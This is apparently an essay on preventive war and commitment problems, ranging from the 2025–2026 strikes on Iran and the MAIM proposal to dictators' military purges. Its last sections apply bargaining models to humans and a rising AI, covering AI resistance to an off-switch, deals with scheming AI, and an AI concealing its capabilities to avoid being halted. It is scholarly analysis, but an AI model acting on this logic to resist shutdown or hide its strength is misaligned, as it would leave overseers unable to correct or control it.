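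Estimates of the delay varied widely from the start. An early American intelligence assessment put it at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was closer to two years. President Trump described the result as obliteration. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reported that he was threatening to bomb a site that officials suspected was a new centre of nuclear work. Outsiders have no access to the uranium or the damaged plants, so they can't tell which estimate was more accurate.

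Iran answered the 2025 attack with missiles against Israel and an American base in Qatar, and then restricted inspections. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* describes a law, passed after the attack, that stopped all cooperation beyond the basic requirements of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until Iran's facilities were assured protection. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025), but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones.

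The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at American allies across the region and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz. The American government gave several reasons for this second war, including regime change, so it is a less clear case of preventive attack than the first.

In June 2026 the two governments agreed on a memorandum to end the fighting. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The American concession was easier to reverse. Iran would need time and working centrifuges to reverse the dilution, but an American president could cancel a waiver in a day, and Trump had withdrawn from an earlier nuclear agreement in 2018.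 Both sides had a commitment problem, and the ceasefire collapsed in July.

The situation with inspections has since worsened. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, a September statement on behalf of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, Farrey (2026) told the IAEA's board that inspectors had not entered any declared nuclear facility since June. The agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material. Murphy reports that in the following quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

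Iran's stated reasons resemble the problem that Coe and Vaynman described in Iraq, where inspections that could have proved compliance would also have helped an attacker. Stephen N R reports that a deputy foreign minister suggested in November that the requests for access might be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. A member of parliament wondered whether some inspectors were working for foreign intelligence agencies. Iran may be using these fears as an excuse. There is no verified evidence that it has moved closer to a bomb while the inspectors have been away, but the inspectors cannot rule it out.

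The threats continued in October, when Trump said the United States might have to attack Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near the Natanz enrichment plant. Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) quotes his reason, that if Iran had a nuclear weapon "they would use it". He was expressing a fear that Iran would attack later, rather than a fear of peace on unwelcome terms. In late November he again named the mountain as the target of any new strike, though The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* reports that he also thought a deal was still possible.

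### Self-defence and prevention in law

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a strike against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite a test that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out after a border incident in 1837, under which the need for force must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. A preemptive attack can sometimes pass that test, but a preventive attack almost by definition can't, because the attacker has time to try something else. If there were a right of prevention, every state that expected to lose ground could also claim it. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the Osirak raid in 1981. And no reading of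 self-defence covers the fear of bad terms in a future peace, which drives the attack in Fearon's model.

### The case for threatening AI programmes

Some strategists expect the same reasoning to apply to advanced AI, which might shift power further and faster than nuclear weapons. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way through every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible. But a rival government that believed it was possible might still consider a preventive attack, even at some risk of nuclear war.

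The worked example shows why such a belief would be dangerous. If the rising side were certain to win any later war, waiting would be worth at most 2.8 to the declining side, half of what it would get by attacking now. Earlier promises would count for very little, since the weaker side could not punish the stronger side for breaking them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this danger as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. They therefore expect other states to disable any such project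 before it is finished, which gives each state a reason not to start one. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The means range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that governments make the standoff safer by explaining these steps to one another in advance, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that could distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial use.

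The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. MAIM is therefore a standing threat of preventive attack. It relies on the same logic as the case in Debs and Monteiro's model where arming is fully visible.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence of this kind to a race. Each side in a race tries to speed itself up and slow the other down, whereas mutual deterrence slows both and leaves more time for safety work. They also accept that deterrence risks military escalation.

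### Visibility and red lines

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage requires each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to disrupt it. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what is running inside it, how good the latest algorithms are, or what a company has built but not released. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead from the same evidence.

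The larger the prize, the more reliably the opponent must be able to detect a hidden programme. In the earlier example of hidden arming, where the weapon would win concessions worth 10, a two-thirds chance of detection was enough to deter the rising side. If the concessions are worth 100 and nothing else changes, the chance of detection has to be about 96 per cent. Otherwise the rising side will risk arming in secret, or its opponent will start attacking on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

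Defenders of MAIM can reply that the leading projects employ many people, that spies can recruit some of them, and that the largest data centres are too big to hide. This seems right for current projects, but it is less reassuring if the decisive step is a new algorithm known to a small group. Better intelligence could also make a government more willing to attack by showing it how far behind it is.

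Even a government that can see everything a rival's AI programme does must decide how much progress is too much. Iran's enrichment levels could be measured, and a nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI improves through many training runs, on computers that may also serve customers and medical researchers. Fearon's model of bargaining over territory suggests that a rising side in this position will keep each step just small enough that its rival would rather tolerate it than fight. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at AI systems that design their own successors with little human involvement. But AI already contributes a good deal to its own development, so this too is a matter of degree. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, supports the general idea but argues that it needs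 changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

A state could overestimate or underestimate the threat from a rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a scenario in which an American project pulls ahead of China's but does not produce superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes in this scenario, but Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

### How much sabotage would achieve

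A state that expects an attack on its data centres can spread its computing over more sites, bury some of them and improve its security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which they consider dangerously unstable. The mild steps on the escalation ladder matter because governments might take them.

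Sabotage may also gain little time, because a trained model can be copied and researchers remember what they have learned. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no campaign against large data centres could prevent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage would work in the first place, as the title of their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, indicates.

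The proponents' best answer is that a short delay could matter more in AI than it did for Iraq. If a project is months away from a decisive lead, a rival that gains half a year might catch up. The threat of attack may also deter even if the attack would cause only a short delay, because a company or government about to spend hundreds of billions on a data centre has a lot to lose.

The attacks on nuclear programmes suggest another difficulty with MAIM, which is that carrying out the threat can make the target's later work harder to monitor. Iraq's programme went into hiding after the attack on Osirak, and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the attacks of June 2025. MAIM depends on being able to see a rival's programme more than either campaign did. A single attack on an AI programme might delay it by some months and leave the attacker unable to see the programme that follows.

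### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them, whereas the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear arsenals. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either of them going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for as long as it remains theoretical. This second reason to doubt an attack is weaker, because superintelligence will become harder to dismiss as AI improves.

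But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a likely place for a war between the two powers.

Some also fear that AI could cancel out nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and mobile missiles or by making missile defence reliable. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. If he is right, the power shift would be much smaller than in the calculation above, because the weaker side could still inflict terrible damage. But a government that believed AI could cancel out deterrence might be quick to fire in a crisis.

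Researchers disagree widely about how likely all this makes a preventive war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, at the low end. States have usually refrained from attacking nuclear programmes, even when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, which supports RAND's view. This evidence is weak, though, because none of those programmes threatened to make its owner permanently dominant.

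Proponents answer sceptics by appealing to the commitment problem. Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who wrote of artificial superintelligence (ASI) in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores what a leading state could do to earn some trust. A rival that is unsure whether dominance is possible, or whether the leader would abuse it, may need only modest reassurance to hold back.

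The danger also counts against plans to win an AI race outright. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to build a clear lead and then use part of that lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that his plan seems to assume that China would not launch a preventive war to stop this. They doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence, but think it might start if American leaders keep insisting that it already is.

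## Rulers who purge rising subordinates

The same commitment problem can arise inside a single government. A ruler needs capable generals and ministers, but a general who wins battles and the loyalty of his troops also becomes able to seize power. The general cannot credibly promise never to do so, and the ruler cannot credibly promise never to purge him by dismissal, arrest or execution.

Rulers have good reason to worry about coups. *Purging Militaries*, which introduces a dataset on purges, notes that about three quarters of dictators who lose power lose it that way.

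### How each side's fear feeds the other's

Suppose a general's post is worth 6 to him and the ruler's is worth 10. A coup now would succeed with probability 0.4, and he gets nothing if it fails or if the ruler purges him first. A coup is therefore worth 4 to him on average. He prefers to keep his post if he feels safe in it, but a coup is the better choice if he thinks the chance of a purge is more than one in three.

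The ruler makes a similar calculation. Power is worth 10 to him, and a purge would leave him with 8 on average, because he would lose a capable general and risk a revolt. If he leaves the general alone and the general attempts a coup, he can expect only 6. He will therefore purge the general if he thinks an attempt is more than 50 per cent likely.

A victory in war might raise the general's chance of succeeding in a coup to 0.55. He would then strike if he saw more than an 8 per cent chance of a purge, and the ruler would purge him if an attempt seemed more than 36 per cent likely. Each man knows that the other is now quicker to act, though neither has become more hostile. A rumour that would have been harmless before the victory may now lead the general to take precautions that look to the ruler like a plot. The general is the rising side, and the danger comes from a first-strike advantage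 that grows with his strength.

The ruler could reward loyalty more generously. If the general's post were worth 8, he would strike only when the chance of a purge exceeded 31 per cent. But a reward is worth little to a general who doubts he will live to enjoy it.

### Loyalty before competence

A ruler can avoid the problem by appointing people who will never be strong. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin argue that weak and vulnerable dictators in particular choose mediocre but loyal ministers. A well-informed minister is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed.

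Suppose half of all plots would succeed with a minister's help, and he gains 10 from joining a successful plot and loses 12 from joining a failed one. A minister who can't tell which plots would succeed would lose 1 on average by joining, so he stays loyal and the ruler survives every plot. A minister who can tell joins the half that would succeed, so the ruler survives only the other half.

Egorov and Sonin also find a commitment problem in how dictators punish treason. A dictator would do best to promise a failed plotter a punishment milder than death, but he cannot bind himself to keep that promise once he has caught him. They think this helps explain why democracies generally have more talented people in government. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) argues that a minister whom no other ruler would employ has more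 reason to keep the present one in power.

### How a ruler becomes too strong to remove

Most rulers start out with allies who helped them into office and could remove them. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik models how a ruler can use his position to take more power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while that threat is credible, and established once the ruler has gained so much power that his allies can no longer threaten him.

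Secrecy helps a ruler gain power over his allies. A coup is dangerous for those who attempt it, so his allies won't rebel over every suspicion, and he can gain a little power at a time if his moves go unnoticed. Each gain makes the next one safer. These gains resemble the small slices of territory in Fearon's model.

Rulers often purge subordinates publicly. Saddam Hussein ordered suspected officers to be named and executed in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong Un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. The political scientist Jun Sudduth therefore asked how rulers can get away with public purges.

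### Why rulers strike when officers are weak

In the example of the general, a purge is equally safe however strong he is. Sudduth (2016) drops that assumption in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*. In her model, dismissed officers keep their influence over their supporters for a while, so officers who see a purge begin can attempt a coup before it weakens them.

Suppose a coup destroys a fifth of the pie, as war did in the earlier example. The officers' chance of success is 0.2 now but will recover to 0.6 in the next period. If the ruler does nothing, he will have to give them 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the pie in that period to prevent a coup. A coup now is worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to them. He can therefore purge enough of them to cut their later chance from 0.6 to 0.2, and they will tolerate it because rebelling would gain them nothing. He then has to give them only 0.16, so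 the purge is worth up to 0.32 to him.

If the officers' chance of success is already 0.5, the ruler can safely cut the later chance only to 0.5, and he saves just 0.08. At 0.6 he can't safely purge anyone. If their chance is 0.7 now and will fall to 0.6, they rebel immediately even if he leaves them alone, because they expect him to take advantage of their later weakness. (The model doesn't let him buy them off first. Sudduth points out that this would fail anyway if the shift were large enough, which is Powell's general condition.)

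Sudduth predicts that rulers will purge when the threat of a coup is low, whereas many scholars had expected purges when it was greatest. In the simple preventive story, a ruler purges a general when he sees him becoming dangerous, but by the time the danger is obvious, a purge may be the surest way to provoke a coup. Sudduth's ruler still has a preventive motive, since he expects the officers to recover, but he acts while they are weak and purges only as many as they will tolerate. The officers face a preventive choice of their own, because the purge shifts power against them and a coup could stop it.

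To test the prediction, Sudduth collected news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted a purge when a leader removed officers who were popular, opposed his policies or were suspected of plotting. Leaders purged officers in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. *Purging Militaries* uses a broader definition that includes dismissals for incompetence or crime, and finds a purge in about a quarter of the years that countries spent under autocratic rule. The rate is similar in most regions, though lower in Latin America.

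Sudduth reasoned that officers are weakest just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that enough armed men support the new leader, so few will join a plot against him. Her data fit this. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were less likely than other leaders to be overthrown in one during roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge officers during roughly their first six. Leaders who had come to power in other ways faced their highest risk of a coup at the start, when they purged least.

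Punishment of the losing side probably doesn't explain this pattern. Sudduth left out officers who had fought against the coup, and the pattern remained when she also excluded those with close links to the old government. She then estimated each leader's risk of losing power in a coup and compared it with the norm for his country. When the risk was unusually low, purges were more common and reached higher-ranking officers. This second test is not fully independent of the first, because she estimated the risk partly from how each leader had come to power and how long ago.

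The finding concerns when rulers purge, and they may still target the most dangerous people. Goldring and Matthews's *To Purge or Not to Purge?* finds that dictators more often purge members of a regime's first generation of elites, who have their own connections and can bargain from strength. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, reports that imprisonment was the most common method in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. A prisoner can't easily plot revenge, as a demoted or exiled rival might, and jailing him is less likely than killing him to provoke violence from his allies.

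### What a purge costs

A ruler who misjudges his officers' strength can cause the coup he fears. In Uganda, President Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. In Guinea-Bissau, the dismissal of the military chief of staff in 1998 led to a rebellion. Elected rulers face this problem too. In 1999, Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, waited until his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, was abroad to dismiss him. Officers loyal to Musharraf refused to obey his replacement and within 17 hours had arrested the replacement and Sharif.

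Rulers who carry out a purge and stay in power tend to be safer afterwards. Sudduth (2026) reports in *Double-Edged Swords* that a military purge in the past three years reduces the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13 per cent. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) found that purges after a civil conflict may help prevent another. Other statistical work has found that purges increase the risk of coups. The findings on leader removal and coups could both be true if a purge is dangerous while it is under way but makes rulers safer if they survive it.

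Purges make the ruler safer but weaken the army. They remove skilled officers, whose successors learn that talent attracts suspicion. Officers report what the ruler wants to hear and avoid acting on their own judgement because it may look like disloyalty. Frequent dismissals also break up the working relationships that large operations depend on.

Saddam Hussein's army had trouble with complex operations for much of its war with Iran in the 1980s. When he realised that he could lose power if Iraq were defeated, he began promoting officers on merit and encouraging commanders to communicate and train together. Iraqi performance improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988. This is unusually good evidence that his earlier methods had held the army back, although other things also changed late in the war.

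### The Red Army, 1937–1941

In May 1937 Stalin moved Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a deputy defence commissar and one of the army's leading thinkers, from Moscow to a provincial command. The secret police arrested him less than two weeks later. In June, after a secret trial, they shot him and seven other senior commanders. By the usual count, the purge removed three of the army's five marshals, 13 of 15 army commanders, 50 of 57 corps commanders and 154 of 186 division commanders.

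Historians have found no good evidence of a military plot, but the historian Peter Whitewood argues that Stalin genuinely feared that foreign agents had penetrated the army. Stalin already controlled the party and the secret police, so the officers had little chance of resisting, which fits Sudduth's argument. But her model concerns rulers who weaken their rivals gradually. She treats large-scale killing as a rare case, possible only for rulers who have already secured their power.

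The purge removed a much smaller share of lower-ranking officers. The historian Roger Reese found from Soviet records that the army discharged about 34,000 officers in 1937 and 1938 and had taken back more than 11,000 of them by 1940. That puts the share removed at around 4 to 8 per cent of the officer corps, compared with older estimates of between a quarter and half. Konstantin Rokossovsky, one of those who returned, left prison in 1940 and became one of the most successful Soviet commanders of the Second World War.

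Historians disagree about how much the purge hurt the army. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939, it lost about 127,000 dead and missing in little more than three months, against about 26,000 on the Finnish side. German staff officers concluded that the Red Army was no match for a modern force. But in August 1939 the same army, under Georgy Zhukov, had crushed a Japanese force on the Mongolian border. The army also grew from about 1.5 million men in 1938 to about 5 million by June 1941, and Reese argues that it would have been badly short of trained officers even without the purge.

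The army's expansion explains much of the inexperience among junior officers, but less about the high command, where the purge was concentrated, or the fear the purge left behind. In 1937 Stalin restored political commissars who shared authority with commanders. He returned sole command to the officers in August 1940, after the Finnish war, which suggests that he saw the damage. In March 1941 the head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, passed on warnings of a German attack but advised Stalin to treat reports that war would come that spring as disinformation. Golikov may have believed what he wrote, but several of his predecessors had died in the purges, so he also had good reason to confirm Stalin's view.

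### China's generals, 2023–2026

Xi Jinping began a new round of military purges around 2023, when he removed his defence minister, Li Shangfu. *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom the authorities officially purged between 2022 and February 2026. It lists another 65 as missing or potentially purged because they were absent from meetings they should have attended. The two groups include 41 of the 47 people who held the rank of general in 2022 or reached it afterwards.

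In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of the country's top general, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. The party leadership expelled both in September. The official charges include forming cliques, disloyalty and taking huge bribes, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline* (2026). On 29 October a party meeting confirmed the earlier purges. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, reports 33 expulsions from the party that day, though these may include civilians. Only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, are now filled. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) identifies the two members as Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, a general who oversees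 military discipline.

It is hard to tell how much of this is prevention. The army's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining Xi's authority as chairman of the commission. Sudduth says Xi's motive for removing Zhang is unclear, but notes that a respected commander who holds a powerful post for years can build a following even if he is loyal. There was also real corruption, especially in buying equipment for the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026), the political scientist Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang a red herring, since almost everyone at the top of the army has given, taken or tolerated bribes. Another contributor, Taylor Fravel, thinks the depth of the purge suggests dissatisfaction with the generals' performance.

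Xi's purge seems too broad to be explained by a few rising rivals. Of the 35 generals he had promoted since 2020, 32 appear to have come under investigation, and Lin and colleagues list 29 as purged or potentially purged. Egorov and Sonin's dictators choose subordinates for their loyalty, but doing so apparently did not make Xi feel safe.

The purges' effect on large exercises is better documented than their effect on how the army would fight. In 2024 China launched big exercises around Taiwan three or four days after events that angered it. In 2025 the delay was 19 days for the April exercise, which looked hastily organised, and 12 days for the December one. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. Political decisions may explain some of these changes, and China's routine military activity increased in the same year.

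In February, only 11 of 52 key leadership posts had permanent holders, and acting officers filled another 23. Xi has since promoted new generals to important commands, but in August CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that many senior roles still appeared to have only acting or unconfirmed officers. In November, *Peace Disease* (2026), by Byman, Seth Jones and Eric Heginbotham, judged that China's military would probably show significant weaknesses in a war, including in joint operations and mission command, the practice of letting subordinates decide how to carry out an order. Purges would probably worsen both weaknesses, but a military with little recent combat experience might have them anyway.

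Christensen thinks the turmoil makes an invasion of Taiwan less likely in the next year or two but does little to prevent a blockade, which is much easier. He worries more that, if Xi purged the generals for doubting that the army could meet his goals for 2027, their successors will tell him only good news. Joel Wuthnow, another specialist on the Chinese military, thinks the army may eventually emerge stronger under younger and better-educated commanders, but he adds that they may be less able to restrain Xi if he becomes too optimistic about a war.

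### Living with strong subordinates

Some rulers manage to keep capable people around them. Magaloni (2017), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a dictator who cannot commit to treating loyal allies well is always in danger, because they have little reason to support his regime rather than plot against it. Ruling parties and elections can make his promises more credible. Boix and Svolik (2009) make a similar case for politburos, governing councils and legislatures. Regular meetings under accepted rules let allies see what the ruler is doing, so they are less likely to rebel over a mistaken suspicion and he is less able to gain power secretly.

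Councils restrain a ruler only while their members could still remove him. Boix and Svolik show that rulers abandon such institutions when the balance of power shifts markedly in their favour. China's Central Military Commission still exists, but it has only two members, one of whom is Xi, so it can hardly restrain him. A successful coup can also weaken a council's hold on the ruler, because it leaves the officers who sit on the council too weak for a time to defend it.

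A ruler can directly limit a general's growing strength by rotating commanders every few years, which keeps them from building a personal following. An officer who expects another good post has less reason to fight the transfer. Baturo and Olar caution that researchers often lump such reshuffles together with purges, though a new post may be a reward, a punishment or neither. Rotation weakens the army, because commanders and troops who barely know each other fight less well. It also fails if officers come to see a transfer as the first step towards arrest, as it was for Tukhachevsky.

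Safe retirement would give an ageing general an alternative to a coup. Mexico's ruling party replaced its president every six years for most of the twentieth century, and former presidents could usually expect to be left alone. In China, retirement no longer offers such protection. Eleven of the officers in Lin and colleagues' count had already retired when they fell, seven of them before 2022. A serving general who sees this has less reason to retire quietly, though he may be unable to resist.

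A shared past may make a ruler's promises easier to believe. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that this is why regimes founded by rebels tend to last. Rebel leaders have to give their commanders real power in order to win, and after years of fighting together they can make deals that both sides trust. The Soviet and Chinese regimes came out of civil wars and lasted for generations. But a shared past did not protect Tukhachevsky, who had been one of the Bolsheviks' best commanders in the Russian Civil War, or Zhang Youxia, whose family had been close to Xi's since their fathers' time.

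## Humans, a rising AI and the threat of shutdown

A company that owns a capable AI system is in some ways like a ruler with a gifted general. A more capable system is more useful, but it may also be harder to remove. In terms of the earlier models, AI is the rising side and humans the declining side. The counterpart of a preventive attack is a halt, meaning a human decision to shut down an AI system or stop developing more capable ones.

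The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's two causes of war to this case. He considers future systems that are about as capable as people, can anticipate what others will do, and have goals that conflict with human ones. The last condition is plausible because developers train AI systems indirectly and can't yet make sure that a system ends up with exactly the goals they intended. (An AI's "goals" here are whatever its behaviour reliably promotes. The models don't need it to have feelings.)

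### Why each side may misjudge the other's strength

Goldstein thinks it would be unusually hard to predict who would win a conflict between humans and AI. Developers measure AI mostly with tests, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning. AI systems find their own strategies in training, so even their developers have little insight into how the systems work, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. They also make decisions far faster than people. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and some human weapons, such as biological ones, might not affect an AI. Humans and AI also have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, as human rivals often do.

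Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, because two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI will never be more than a docile tool, which amounts to putting their own chance of winning at 1. If war would destroy a fifth of the pie, as before, war is worth 0.80 to them. If the AI puts its own chance at 0.3, war is worth 0.24 to it. Together they would need 1.04 of the pie, so no division can satisfy both.

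Goldstein adds that each side may bluff, which works better when an opponent's strength is hard to measure, and that humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same data. This last point challenges Fearon's argument that two rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds. It applies less clearly to systems trained largely on human writing, which may reason more like people than Goldstein assumes.

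### Why promises would fail

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large power shift. Research on language models has found that each tenfold increase in data or computing power brings a predictable gain in accuracy, and companies have a financial incentive to keep buying more of both. Some abilities also appear suddenly, with larger models doing tasks that smaller ones could not do at all. Finally, AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems, so each gain could speed up the next.

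In the earlier models, steady growth leads to war only if it adds up to a large enough shift within the time the declining side cares about. Sudden growth is more dangerous because it doesn't allow a series of small concessions and gives humans less time to strengthen their position or reach an agreement.

Some of the most important bargains between humans and an AI would shift power between them. An AI could pursue almost any long-term goal better if it were more capable and nobody could turn it off, so humans might end up bargaining with it over whether it may improve itself and whether it must accept an off-switch. Goldstein compares these issues to the Golan Heights, where whoever held the disputed ground would also be stronger in the next dispute.

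Suppose an AI would win a conflict with probability 0.4 without an off-switch and 0.1 with one. Without the switch, it can insist on 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of each pie. Humans could offer it 0.32 in return for accepting the switch, but afterwards it could enforce only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The AI is the declining side in this bargain, and nobody can enforce the humans' promise to keep giving it 0.32.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a small improvement would make the AI stronger. That seems too pessimistic. Fearon found that states can often divide territory peacefully even when it affects their future strength, if each small piece only slightly shifts the odds of winning a war. Limits on computing power might be negotiated in similarly small steps. An off-switch is harder to divide because it either works or it doesn't.

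Another commitment problem arises once fighting has begun. Both sides may prefer a limited war, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often found limits both could recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on gas, partly because each had something similar to lose. But an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, and its data centres may be in human cities.

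### Which cause matters more

Goldstein does not rank the two causes, but he notes that commitment problems can lead to war even between sides that know everything about each other. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives commitment problems more weight. It considers deals between humans and a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Redwood thinks the main obstacle to such deals is that humans may struggle to make promises the AI can believe.

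Redwood also draws on Powell to argue that what looks like a problem of private information can be a commitment problem. An AI might reveal its abilities and goals if humans could bind themselves not to use that information against it. Without such a commitment, disclosure would weaken the AI's bargaining position, so it may say nothing.

Better measurement would help humans and AIs agree on who would win a conflict now, but it wouldn't make either side's promises about the future more credible. It could even cause a conflict sooner, since the declining side in Fearon's model attacks only if it sees the power shift coming.

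### When humans would choose to halt

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, presents a two-period model of the choice to halt an AI's growth. Humans and the AI first agree on how to divide resources. The terms depend on how much the AI needs humans, how much humans would lose if bargaining failed, and the AI's other sources of bargaining power. Humans can then halt the AI's growth, which keeps the current terms in place, or let it grow and bargain again.

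Humans halt if the later agreement would leave them worse off than today's. If they would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level at which the two sides could still reach an agreement. Mohseni calls a halt inefficient if some later division would have left both sides at least as well off as halting, and one of them better off.

One of his examples shows how much both sides can lose. Human welfare runs from 0 to 1 and stood at 0.63 before AI. At first, an AI that cares nothing for humans still depends on them, so bargaining gives humans about 62 per cent of the resources and a welfare of 0.84. The AI produces 0.76 units of whatever its goal is. In the second period it is fifty times as capable. If it also no longer needs humans, it has no reason to leave them anything, so they halt because their welfare would otherwise fall to about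 0.13. That figure assumes that humans would lose four fifths of what they had before AI in a breakdown.

But by the second period, the AI would also have made resources far more productive in human hands. Humans would need only 19 per cent of them to keep their welfare at 0.84, and the AI would still produce about 81 units instead of 0.76. To avoid a halt, the AI would promise humans that share. Once it was strong, though, it could produce 100 units by keeping everything, so humans have no reason to believe the promise.

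If the AI could bind itself, there would be no wasteful halts. Whenever some later division was better for both sides than halting, the AI would commit to it and humans would let the AI grow. Humans would still halt the AI when no such division existed.

An AI that cares somewhat about humans can make wasteful halts more common. Mohseni measures alignment as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare rather than its own goal. He checks a range of later situations that differ in the AI's independence and bargaining power. Humans halt wastefully in 65 per cent of them when the weight is 0, 86 per cent when it is 0.8, 43 per cent when it is 0.99, and none once it reaches 0.998. An AI with a weight of 0.8 gives humans all the resources in the first period, when it can produce little with them. That raises human welfare to 0.95, so humans have more to lose by letting the AI grow.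 The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on the numbers chosen for the model and the units in which it measures each side's payoff.

Halting may be harder than it is in the model, where a halt always works and lasts, the AI never resists, and humans keep all the benefits they already have. If halting meant giving up some of those benefits, humans would accept somewhat worse future terms before resorting to it.

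### Why a capable AI might hide its strength

Humans can halt an AI at the right moment only if they know how capable it has become. Mohseni's second result is that a policy of halting highly capable AIs gives them a reason to appear weak.

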